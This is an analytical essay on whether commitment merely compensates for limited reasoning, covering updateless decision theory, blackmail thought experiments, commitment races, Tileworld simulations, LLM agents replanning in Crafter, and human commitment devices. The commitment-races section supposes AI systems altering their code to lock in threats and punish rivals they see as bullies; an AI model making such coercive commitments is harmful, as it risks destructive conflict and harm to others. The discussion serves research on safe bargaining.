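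The compensation view is therefore right that a better agent might not need the outside device. Faster thinking wouldn't remove the need, though, because the standard agent in these examples already reasons perfectly, and more computing power wouldn't make her pay on tails. The updateless agent can do without the device because she follows a different rule of choice. She still behaves as if she were bound, since she hands over $100 that she could keep without any penalty. This committed policy is worth $4,950 to her in advance, even when thinking takes no time or effort.

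*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* goes further and proposes that the theory is about commitment rather than choice. On this view, paying on tails is "cooperating with your past self", and the theory's recommendations stay the same.

In the hitchhiker's case and the mugging, the policy is valuable because somebody else predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. This is what the strategic view says about commitment, and it is close to Schelling's account of threats and promises. With the urn, where nothing responds to her policy, she does just as well by updating. (Problems with infinitely many choices, like Eve's, are an exception.)

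The theory doesn't explain how anyone becomes able to behave this way, any more than the proofs about moving first explain where a binding device comes from. Dai was writing about which decision algorithm an AI should use, and an AI's designer might be able to build the disposition in. A person who finds the theory convincing may still keep her $100. The predictor also has to be able to tell which kind of agent she is. Programs that can read each other's code can do this easily, but most people can't do it easily.

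### Is it rational to pay?

The philosopher William MacAskill begins *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by observing that many people in the "rationality community" around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists don't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main complaint is that the theory gives "insane recommendations".

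Blackmail shows what he means. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it got out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She starts it only if she predicts he will pay. A victim who follows a standard theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She can predict this, so she blackmails him.

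Now suppose that 0.09% of the time she mistakenly starts the program against someone who won't pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), less than the $1,000 that a policy of paying costs. So an updateless victim refuses, even when the threat has arrived and refusing is certain to cost him a million dollars. If she made this mistake 0.11% of the time, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and he would pay.

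Schwarz thinks that someone who has already received the threat should obviously pay. Even if people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, this victim has been, and he can't change that. Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that updateless agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if we also count the people who were never threatened because they would have refused. Schwarz thinks this second comparison is reasonable for an engineer choosing which decision rule to build into an agent so that it does well over its whole life. It doesn't follow that the rule gives the right answer to a victim deciding what to do now.

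Even the engineer might have reason to choose another rule, since someone could punish followers of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no theory can do best in every possible situation. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on how she reached her decision. The hitchhiker's problem is fair in this sense because the driver doesn't care why she pays. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness and that one is hard to give. Someone who punished everybody who acted like a copy of a particular agent would be responding only to actions, yet that agent would always lose.

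Schwarz gives an example with no blackmailer to deter. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory tells him to have children, even though nothing he does can affect whether he was born. He then has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist in his position.

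Defenders of the theory appeal to what agents would choose in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. A standard agent would bind herself to pay the driver, and paying without being bound has the same result. Critics can deny this step, because signing a contract and paying voluntarily are different acts at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal decision theory tells its followers to stop using it for future problems as soon as they can, and they think the correct theory would endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

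Their other argument uses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a player can see, before she chooses, whether the predictor has put in the million. An evidential decision theorist would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves it out. She would therefore pay for a blindfold, because with it on she would take only one box and probably get the million. It seems wrong for a perfectly rational person to pay to know less. An updateless agent never needs to, because she takes only one box even when she can see the million.

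Schwarz suggests a simpler way to get the benefits by changing what the agent cares about. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than give in. If he values not giving in at more than $999,000, refusing is his best act by any standard theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. He doesn't need a binding device or a new decision theory. This may best explain how people keep commitments, though it works less well for counterfactual mugging, where it is hard to see what feeling would make someone pay.

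Whichever side is right about rationality, an agent with unlimited reasoning still gains from being committed to pay on tails. The two sides disagree about whether she would need a contract to make her pay, so their dispute does little to support the compensation view.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

Real agents can't apply the formula as it stands. Suppose an agent learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing between two acts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, and a policy assigns an act to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. She also has to work out the consequences of each policy, including how people trying to predict her will respond. Dai points out that she can't be certain of these consequences because she isn't "logically omniscient". He assumes that she has some "mathematical intuition" that gives her probabilities for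 them, but leaves open how it would work.

Functional decision theory has a related difficulty. A decision procedure has only one correct output for a given input, so an agent who imagines hers giving a different one has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it isn't clear what she should conclude from the supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they lack a satisfactory account of this, but note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That is a fair reply for an agent with limited computing power, who may not know what her procedure will output, but it is less clear that it would help an agent who knew every mathematical truth.

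Limited computation also makes it hard to say what the agent's starting beliefs are. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin toss. If the digit is odd, he asks for $100, and if it is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her. If she works out that the digit is odd before choosing her policy, paying is worth −$100, so she no longer has a reason to commit to it and she refuses.

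Avoiding arithmetic for this reason would be foolish, since she may need the digit for something else. The less she thinks before fixing her policy, the more likely she is to fix a bad one. One compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking, and she still pays the hitchhiker's driver. She won't pay the mugger who uses π if she has already worked out that the digit is odd, but that may be an acceptable loss, because few people are likely to meet him.

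The compromise is harder to maintain against a rival who doesn't follow it. Thinking carefully about a rival can reveal what he has committed to, and an agent may do better not knowing this.

### Chicken and commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If neither does, they crash and get −10 each.

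A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins if the other driver still has his. He can no longer make her swerve, so his best response is to swerve himself. But if both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that very capable agents could face this situation whenever they bargain. He calls agents "bullies" and "cowards" if they choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they will give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputations. Each therefore has a reason to commit before she learns what the other has committed to, since learning it will make her give way.

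The order in which the drivers learn about each other matters more here than clock time. If one driver works out by thinking that the other will never swerve, he is in the same position as if he had seen the other throw his steering wheel out of the window. So each has to decide how long to think about the other before committing, and has a reason to stop early. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so there is the same pressure to do it early.

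A simple calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each driver thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will throw away his wheel without waiting to see what she does. If she throws away hers, she expects

3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 3 − 13*q*.

If she waits, she will have to swerve when he has committed, and otherwise they can toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each of them 2 on average. So waiting is worth

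*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*.

Committing is better if *q* is less than 1/12, or about 8%. If both drivers put *q* at 5%, each expects 2.35 from committing and 1.95 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Both calculated correctly, but from wrong beliefs about each other. To discover the error before acting, they would have had to give up the chance to commit.

Two drivers who knew they reasoned identically could avoid this by following functional decision theory. Each would see that if she commits, the other will too, so both would wait. The danger remains for agents who reason a little differently or don't know how alike they are.

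Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought, to severely punish anyone who tries to bully them, but that define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

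Suppose two systems have to share 10 units of energy, and the second can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3, which is two thirds of the most each could get. Either rule would work if both systems used it, but if the first has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands add up to about 11.7 units. Each system treats its demand as its fair share and will punish the other for refusing it.

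Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent agents might make foolish commitments, because they have a reason to commit before they have finished thinking, when they may be less wise than they later become. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people by saying that people can't make arbitrary commitments, whereas an AI might be able to by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have made such commitments. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything. He calls his claims "weakly held" and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

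### Why the theory doesn't ensure coordination

Updateless agents can still have these conflicts, even though they can keep agreements that other agents would break. In the example of the two drivers, the best policy depends on *q*, which is part of an agent's starting beliefs, and the theory doesn't specify what those should be. Two updateless drivers can therefore both follow the theory correctly and still crash, which happens if both put *q* at 5%. If both put it at 20%, they both wait and get 2 each. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first commits and gets 3, and the second gets 1.

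A defender can reply that an updateless agent doesn't have to ignore what she learns. Her policy can be to keep going unless she sees that the other driver has committed himself. This protects her from a crash, but if he can predict her policy, he will commit himself and she will always be the one who swerves. If she instead keeps going whatever he does, they may crash. She has to decide which risk is worse before she knows much about him, so she is relying on her starting beliefs again.

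Her policy could also make bullying unprofitable without making a crash certain. Suppose she keeps going 8% of the time even when she sees that he has thrown away his wheel. He then gets

0.92 × 3 − 0.08 × 10 = 1.96,

which is slightly less than the 2 he could have had by cooperating. If he knows this, he has no reason to commit. But if he commits anyway, her policy gives her 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.12, when she could have had 1 by always swerving. It also works only if they agree about what cooperating means. In Kokotajlo's example, each system would regard the other as the bully and would be willing to pay to punish it.

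It is reasonable to hope that very intelligent agents would find a new and better solution, but greater intelligence may help less here than with most problems. Getting better at chess helps a player beat a given opponent, but not a copy of herself. Bargaining may be similar, because as both sides become more capable, they get better both at finding agreements and at finding ways to take a bit more than their share. It isn't obvious which ability would grow faster.

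### Could superintelligent agents easily avoid the race?

A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that the time pressure is mostly imaginary. The post is about agents so far apart that they can influence each other only by simulation. Such an agent can think for as long as she likes about what to demand, provided she commits before she simulates the other side and sees its commitment, and doesn't use so much computing power in deciding that others can't simulate her.

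The post also describes a way to limit the damage if the two sides' demands conflict. Suppose they are dividing a pie, and each commits to a share without looking at the other's commitment. If each asks for 49%, there is no conflict. If each asks for 51%, they take half each, and each then destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share is below 51%. Since each cut increases the other side's shortfall, they keep cutting until each has 47%. They each lose 3 points over a small disagreement, instead of losing the whole pie.

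The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, someone could demand 70%, hoping the other side had asked for only 30%, and still get 49% if she was wrong. The punishment makes large demands risky, because if both sides asked for 60% and applied the same kind of rule, each would get only 20%.

The author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author wrote that the argument assumes both sides can think clearly about what to demand without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be open to threats. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later added a second note reporting a "potentially fatal flaw".

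The flaw concerns agents who have made themselves like "a rock with an ultimatum", which won't change its demand whatever anyone does. Suppose an agent resists threats, except from rivals who became rocks *before* realising that she would make this exception. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged them, and it saves her from pointless fights. But if many agents make it, becoming a rock is a winning strategy for anyone who hasn't worked out that it is one. An agent can then gain by thinking less, and the race may start again.

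A commenter replied that refusing to deal with a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, so refusing can still deter such decisions. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but had become less sure that they would. The author still thought the rule about the pie could stop a small conflict from becoming a disaster.

Researchers are still looking for safeguards of this kind. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which aim to improve the results of bargaining without making anyone worse off. Making conflict less harmful isn't enough, because it can also make committing more attractive. If the drivers in Chicken fitted thick bumpers, so that a crash gave them −1 each instead of −10, committing would be worth 3 − 4*q* and would be the better choice whenever *q* was below a third.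 Without the bumpers, two drivers who put *q* at 20% would both wait and get 2 each, but with them both would throw away their steering wheels and get −1 each.

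## Simulated agents: what happens to commitment when planning gets cheaper

In a simulation, researchers can change how long an agent takes to think and leave everything else the same. If commitment only makes up for slow thinking, its advantage should disappear as planning time approaches zero. Several researchers have tested this with artificial agents derived from the design Bratman and colleagues published in 1988.

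### The filter and the override

In this design, a filter screens the options an agent notices before the agent weighs them. By default, it blocks any option that clashes with the agent's current plans, so the agent spends no time weighing it. An override lets a clashing option through if it shows signs of being important.

Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York. Normally she would ignore other events that weekend, but then one of her favourite artists announces a show in the Washington area. The override lets her consider this option, but after comparing the two she may still go to New York. If she chooses the artist's show, she also has to revise the rest of her plans by cancelling the hotel and selling her tickets.

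Cariani points out that the override has to take less effort than deliberation, so it can't predict perfectly what deliberation would conclude. It will sometimes reopen a question needlessly, and sometimes leave out an option that the agent would have chosen.

He accepts that an agent doesn't need these two layers if its computing power is effectively unlimited for the task. This is the compensation view applied to a single mechanism. But he doubts that all planning will become that easy. For example, a speaker deciding when to change the subject of a conversation faces possibilities too open-ended for brute computation.

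### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to test such designs. An agent pushes tiles into holes on a grid and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and vanish around it.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, where the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. The agent always knew where the holes were and planned a route to one at a time. They measured its score as a share of the maximum possible, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. A "cautious" agent replanned after every step, another replanned after four steps, and a "bold" one replanned only when it had finished its plan.

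When making a plan took 4 units of time, the bold agent did best. To see why, suppose a hole is ten squares away, each step takes one unit of time, and the agent stands still while it plans. The table shows how long each agent takes to reach the hole.

| Planning time | Replans every step | Replans every 4 steps | Replans when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 22 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 11 |
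| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Kinny and Georgeff found that the bold agent's lead narrowed when planning took less time, as the table suggests. The cautious agent caught up in fast-changing worlds, where a bold agent keeps walking towards holes that have already disappeared.

But they also tried a bold agent that replanned when its target hole vanished, and it did better at every rate of change. This override takes very little computation, since the agent only has to notice that the hole is gone. So some of the poor performance that seemed to come from commitment came from failing to notice changes. An agent can be firmly committed to a target and still drop it when it becomes impossible to reach.

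These results support the weaker claim that commitment loses some of its benefit as thinking gets easier. They don't settle the strict claim, because planning always took some time in the runs Kinny and Georgeff reported.

Pollack (1994), in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a world where the agent had more to reason about. It had to watch its fuel and refill at a gas station. It could stockpile tiles and carry several at once, though carrying several burned fuel faster. It scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The least committed agent interrupted whatever it was doing to weigh each change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

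More committed agents tended to do better, up to a point beyond which extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference grew as the world sped up, then shrank, and was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them. In a faster world, the agent loses more by stopping to think. But in a very fast world it can complete only a few tasks, so it also loses more by ignoring a good opportunity.

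She varied the speed of the world, not how long thinking took. A slower world gives the agent more time to move as well as to think, so this isn't a clean test of the compensation view. That view does predict the small gap in slow worlds, but the gap is also small in very fast worlds, which shows that commitment doesn't always become more useful as an agent gets slower relative to its surroundings.

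### Slow thinking or short-sighted planning?

Kinny and Georgeff's agents planned for only one hole at a time, so commitment may have been making up for that limit as well as for slow thinking. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole three squares east, with another hole one square beyond it. A third hole then appears two squares west of the agent, and all three will vanish after six steps.

If the agent carries on east, it reaches the two eastern holes after three and four steps and fills both. If it replans and goes to the nearest hole, it fills the western one after two steps. It could not then reach the first eastern hole until step seven, so it fills only one hole. Replanning leaves it one hole worse off, even though the planning took no time. A bold agent would do better here only because it consults a short-sighted planner less often. An agent that could compare whole routes would carry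 on east even if it replanned at every step.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, did include planning that took no time. They ran 25 trials at each setting on a 20 × 20 grid, with planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With zero planning time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for each agent step. Beyond that rate, the cautious agent did better. Holes lasted 600 world steps on average, so at the crossover a typical hole lasted about 21 agent steps, roughly the time it takes to cross the grid.

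The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is odd, because if nothing changes, an agent that replans instantly should keep arriving at the same plan and do just as well. Schut and Wooldridge say that it is better to stick with a plan when the world is unlikely to change, but this doesn't explain why replanning instantly would do worse. The lead has to come from something other than planning time, perhaps from always heading for the nearest hole or from a delay in the simulation that isn't counted as planning time.

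They were mainly interested in an adaptive agent that chooses for itself when to reconsider. It carries on with its plan if

distance to its target < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes,

counting the holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and it expects two new holes, it carries on towards a target four squares away but reconsiders one that is seven squares away.

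When planning was free, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change. No agent could beat one that replanned at every step if its planning were both free and perfect, so this result also suggests that the plans were flawed. When planning took 4 units of time, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one but moved much less.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning got slower, the opposite of what the compensation view would lead us to expect. Schut and Wooldridge say the agent needs to replan sooner because more can happen while it is planning. But this result is weak evidence against the view. Their rule counts the new holes without subtracting the time that replanning would take, so slower planning doesn't directly make the agent replan less.

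The rule is also useless outside Tileworld. Cariani complains that existing explicit rules for reconsideration are either too specific to one task or take too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. The traveller recognises her favourite artist's name at once, which is enough for her to reconsider without first working out what she would lose on the hotel. As thinking gets easier, an agent following this proposal can check more respects before deciding whether to reconsider. If thinking took no effort, it could check them all and weigh them against each other, so deciding whether to reconsider would be the same as deliberating.

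### An agent with no intentions

All these comparisons are between one habit of reconsideration and another. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, wanted to know how far such habits fall short of the best possible play. They treated Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a model that lists every possible state of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward it brings. Solving the model gives the best action for every state.

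An agent with the solution has no intentions in Bratman's sense. It looks at the current state and takes the action the solution lists for it, so it never has to decide whether to reconsider. Like the strategies of Roy's ideal agent, the solution lists actions for every situation without committing the agent to any of them.

The difficulty is the number of states. On a grid of *n* × *n* squares, the agent can be on any square, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4 or 5 × 5, so they used approximations for anything larger. One ignores all but the three nearest holes, and another joins four overlapping 4 × 4 solutions into a window that moves with the agent.

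On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent even when replanning took that agent no time, so a lack of planning time can't explain the result. Simari and Parsons describe a case where two holes are equally close but one is near a group of others. An agent that sees only the nearest hole can't tell which is better, while a full solution picks the one near the group.

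On a 20 × 20 grid the result reversed. The approximations could consider only a small part of the grid or a few of its holes, while the intention-based agent could consider every hole. Even with a planning time of 2, the intention-based agent did much better in slow worlds and never did worse. This suggests that an agent with limited computing power can do better by planning crudely for the real problem than by solving a simplified version of it very well.

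The 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³ states. An agent with unlimited reasoning could solve it exactly, and on average no habit of commitment could improve on the result. This is strong support for the compensation view in worlds of this kind, but it comes from the mathematics of the model and not from the runs, which Simari and Parsons call preliminary. (Their comparison is also a little generous to the approximations, since those agents did their thinking before the game began.)

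### Language models that replan

The same question has come up with agents built on large language models. A popular method called ReAct has the model reason before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planning that often is a good idea.

The language model Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, 100 times under each set of instructions. In Crafter, an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. The model scored 0.343 when it never wrote a plan, 0.379 when it wrote a new plan every four steps, and 0.349 when it wrote one at every step. It also wrote more than three times as much text when planning at every step as when planning every four steps.

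These scores don't penalize the model for generating that text, and the game pauses while it does. Even so, replanning at every step did worse than keeping a plan for four steps. The differences are small, but Paglieri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, where the agent has to find its way through a network it can only partly see. The agent that planned at every step backtracked more than any other.

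Their explanation is that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. In their framework, the cost of planning has three parts: the text, the delay and the instability. They write the instability as

*k* × (how often the agent plans) × (1 − average quality of its plans),

where *k* is a constant. If the plans are perfect, this cost is zero however often the agent plans. The formula is only conceptual, since they never measured its terms directly, but it puts the blame on bad plans and not on planning as such.

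An example shows how much time unreliable replanning can waste. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with an equally good exit ten steps away in each direction. If it picks an exit at random and sticks with it, it gets out in ten steps. If it picks again at random before every step, it wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average. A perfect reasoner could also reconsider before every step, but after the first step one exit would be nearer, and she would keep going towards it.

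So commitment can help an agent that reasons badly, even if thinking uses up none of its resources. Whether this counts against the compensation view depends on what "limited computation" covers. If it means only the resources that thinking uses, the Crafter result is a counterexample. But the model could write just one plan at a time. With unlimited computation, it could have drafted thousands, simulated each and kept the best, which might have removed much of the instability. Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that long stretches of reasoning may distract a model from the most important information, a limit of current models that a better reasoner might not have.

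If the compensation view is right, stronger models should gain less from keeping a fixed plan. Paglieri and colleagues ran further tests on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Crafter, the small model did much worse the more it planned. Gemini also did much worse when it planned at every step, but this was partly because it confused the marker for a plan with other markers from its training. In the network task, Gemini did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for a stronger model to need a plan.

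This doesn't show a clear trend in either direction. Comparing an agent that never plans with one that plans every four steps mostly measures the benefit of *having* a plan, while comparing the four-step planner with one that plans at every step mostly measures the benefit of *keeping* one. A written plan seems to have helped Gemini little in the network task, but on Crafter Gemini still did better when it didn't keep rewriting its plan. Three models from two companies are too few to settle the matter, and Paglieri and colleagues leave the effect of model size open.

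They also trained the small model to decide when to plan. Telling models to plan only when necessary had failed because they tended to plan either always or never. So the researchers first trained the small model on 1,024 games in which the larger one had planned at various intervals, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for playing well. It scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for a version trained in the same two stages without plans. Its score was slightly higher than the larger model's best, and it used 85% less text.

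During reinforcement learning, the model began to write shorter plans and keep them for longer, even without a penalty for planning. The share of plans it completed within 15 steps also rose from 16% to 20%, as judged by another language model. This may be because better plans are worth keeping longer. If so, a more capable agent might reconsider less often because it has less to correct. Such an agent would look committed, even though it would lose nothing by checking its plan at every step.

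When the researchers did penalise planning, the model planned less and its score hardly changed. They suggest that, with enough practice, the model had learned to plan as part of choosing its actions and no longer needed to write plans down.

Written plans, however, also let a person replace the model's plan with her own. With this help, the trained agent finished the game by collecting a diamond, which it never did alone. This took about 20 attempts in the example described in detail. A plan that someone else can read and change is useful for working together, even if it doesn't improve the agent's own thinking. This is closer to Bratman's point about coordination than to the strategic view, since the person and the agent have the same goal.

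### Worlds without rivals

Nothing in these simulations responds to the agent's commitments. Holes appear and vanish at random, and the monsters in Crafter have no access to the agent's plans. So even if the simulations showed conclusively that commitment is useless when planning takes no time or computation, the result would apply only to an agent acting alone, and not to Row, who gains by committing to Down because Column sees the commitment and changes his move.

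The researchers also gave each agent a single, unchanging score to maximise. Such an agent can't face Abraham's problem of having options it can't rank, or be tempted later by something it rejected earlier.

A two-agent version of Tileworld could test the strategic view. Suppose both agents are equally far from a hole worth 3 and another worth 2. If they go for the same hole, each has an even chance of filling it, and the loser gets nothing. An agent that knows its rival will never turn away from the better hole expects 1.5 from competing for it and 2 from the other hole, so it goes to the other hole. The bold rival then gets 3, even if both agents can replan instantly. If both are bold, they each average 1.5.

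## Human evidence: who uses commitments, and what they compensate for

If people commit themselves mainly to make up for limited reasoning, those who reason well should do it less. This is hard to test because committing also takes some reasoning ability. Someone who joins a payroll savings scheme has to foresee that she won't save otherwise, and judge whether the penalties will be enough to stop her spending. A person with the same weakness who reasons less well might never notice that she needs help. So people who use binding devices could reason better than average, even if they all use the devices to make up for a weakness.

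When commitments make up for a weakness, it is usually a lack of self-control, which better reasoning doesn't necessarily cure. Most of the studies below measure patience or self-control rather than reasoning ability, so they are only indirect evidence on whether commitments exist solely to make up for limited reasoning.

### Deadlines and savings accounts

Someone who sets herself a deadline with a penalty probably expects to be tempted to miss it. If she only wanted to avoid rethinking her schedule, she could write it in a diary.

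*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports two field studies and a laboratory study in which people set themselves deadlines, with penalties for missing them. These deadlines improved their performance, but less than some deadlines that other people set. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but only partly solve the problem. If so, people are short of self-control and perhaps of foresight, since someone who could predict her own behaviour perfectly might have chosen better deadlines.

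The benefit of deadlines now looks doubtful. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the second of the original studies with adult students at a large public university in the United States. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters had worked best in the original study, but they had no clear advantage this time. In at least one other experiment, many students chose binding deadlines but didn't seem to complete more tasks because of them, so people may want deadlines that help them little.

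The evidence is better for savings accounts. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) worked with a Philippine bank to design an account that restricted customers' access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and, a month later, offered the account to 710 of them chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After twelve months, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

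This comparison includes the clients who turned the account down, so keen savers choosing to open one can't explain the result. If the offer didn't affect those who refused, the whole effect came from the 28.4% who accepted, and their savings grew by very roughly 285 percentage points more than they otherwise would have (81 ÷ 0.284).

The survey included hypothetical questions about choosing between money sooner and money later. Women who were more patient about future choices than present ones were significantly more likely to open the account. The β-δ discounting model describes this pattern, in which a person wants to save next month but not today. So Ashraf and colleagues provide some evidence that people use such accounts to make up for limited self-control, and their results don't depend on anyone having trouble with calculation.

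But people have to understand their own weakness quite well to choose the right commitment device. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income people were offered an account with regular instalments and chose both their savings plan and their penalty for defaulting. The average effect on bank savings was large, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

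A low penalty can be worse than none. The woman with the Tuesday task would do it to avoid forfeiting 3, but if she had agreed to forfeit only 1, she would skip the task and lose the 1. If she could predict her own behavior accurately, she would choose the larger penalty or refuse the contract. In this case better reasoning makes a binding device more useful, because it helps her choose one that works.

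### Do people who sign contracts want to be bound?

Economists often treat signing a commitment contract as evidence that the signer wants to restrict her later choices. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) question this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, using an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered contracts that could penalise people for going too little but couldn't earn them any money. Many people signed, and they exercised significantly more as a result.

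The researchers also offered contracts for going to the gym *less*. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. It is hard to see how both could solve the same person's self-control problem, since someone who thinks she goes too rarely has no reason to penalise herself for going.

Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to mistaken beliefs and to "noisy valuation", meaning that people make random errors in judging what a contract is worth to them. Suppose that either contract would really leave each person $5 worse off, but she misjudges the value of each by $10, upwards or downwards with equal chance. Half of them will think that the contract to go more is worth having. If the errors are independent, half of *those* people will think the same about the contract to go less. This matches the share in the experiment, though nobody in the example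 has any use for a contract. (The real explanation is probably messier, and some people may simply agree to whatever an experimenter offers.)

This complicates any test of the compensation view. People who reason better would make fewer of these errors and so sign fewer contracts. That would look like support for the view, even though bad reasoning had led people to sign contracts that compensated for nothing.

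The study also tested whether people with self-control problems are more likely to sign commitment contracts. It found little association between signing a contract and being inconsistent over time, or believing oneself to be. Ashraf and colleagues did find an association among women in the Philippines, although they relied on hypothetical questions to measure inconsistency and studied savings rather than exercise. Their finding that the account increased savings doesn't depend on those questions.

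Carrera and colleagues then gave some participants information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, and demand for the contracts fell. The usual theory suggests it should rise, because people who understand their weakness want to be bound. One explanation is that people had been too optimistic about how well the contracts would work. Suppose the woman with the Tuesday task thinks her β is 0.5, so that a penalty of 3 will be enough. If she learns that it is really 0.3, she can work out that doing the task on Tuesday will be worth −6 + 0.3 × 8 = −3.6 to her, which is worse than forfeiting 3. She would skip the task and pay the penalty, so she should refuse the contract, though she might still want one with a larger penalty.

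Their estimates imply that offering the contracts made people worse off overall, and that paying people a fixed amount for each visit would produce the same average change in behaviour more efficiently. So the fact that the contracts changed what people did doesn't show that people benefited from being bound.

### Good self-control and strong habits

A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers automatically. It differs from a rule because someone can have a habit without ever adopting a policy. But it can serve many of the same purposes. A woman who always runs at seven in the morning doesn't have to decide each day whether to go, or argue with herself about it.

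*More than Resisting Temptation* (Galla and Duckworth, 2015) found, in six studies with a total of 2,274 participants, that people with better self-control rely more on habits. We might expect them to rely on habits less if habits mainly protected people from temptation. People with better self-control had stronger habits of eating healthy snacks, exercising and sleeping regularly, and they reported putting less effort into resisting impulses. In another study, teenagers who had better self-control before a five-day meditation retreat had stronger meditation habits three months later. In a third, habits of studying helped to explain why students with better self-control completed more homework, got better grades and were more likely to stay in college after their first year.

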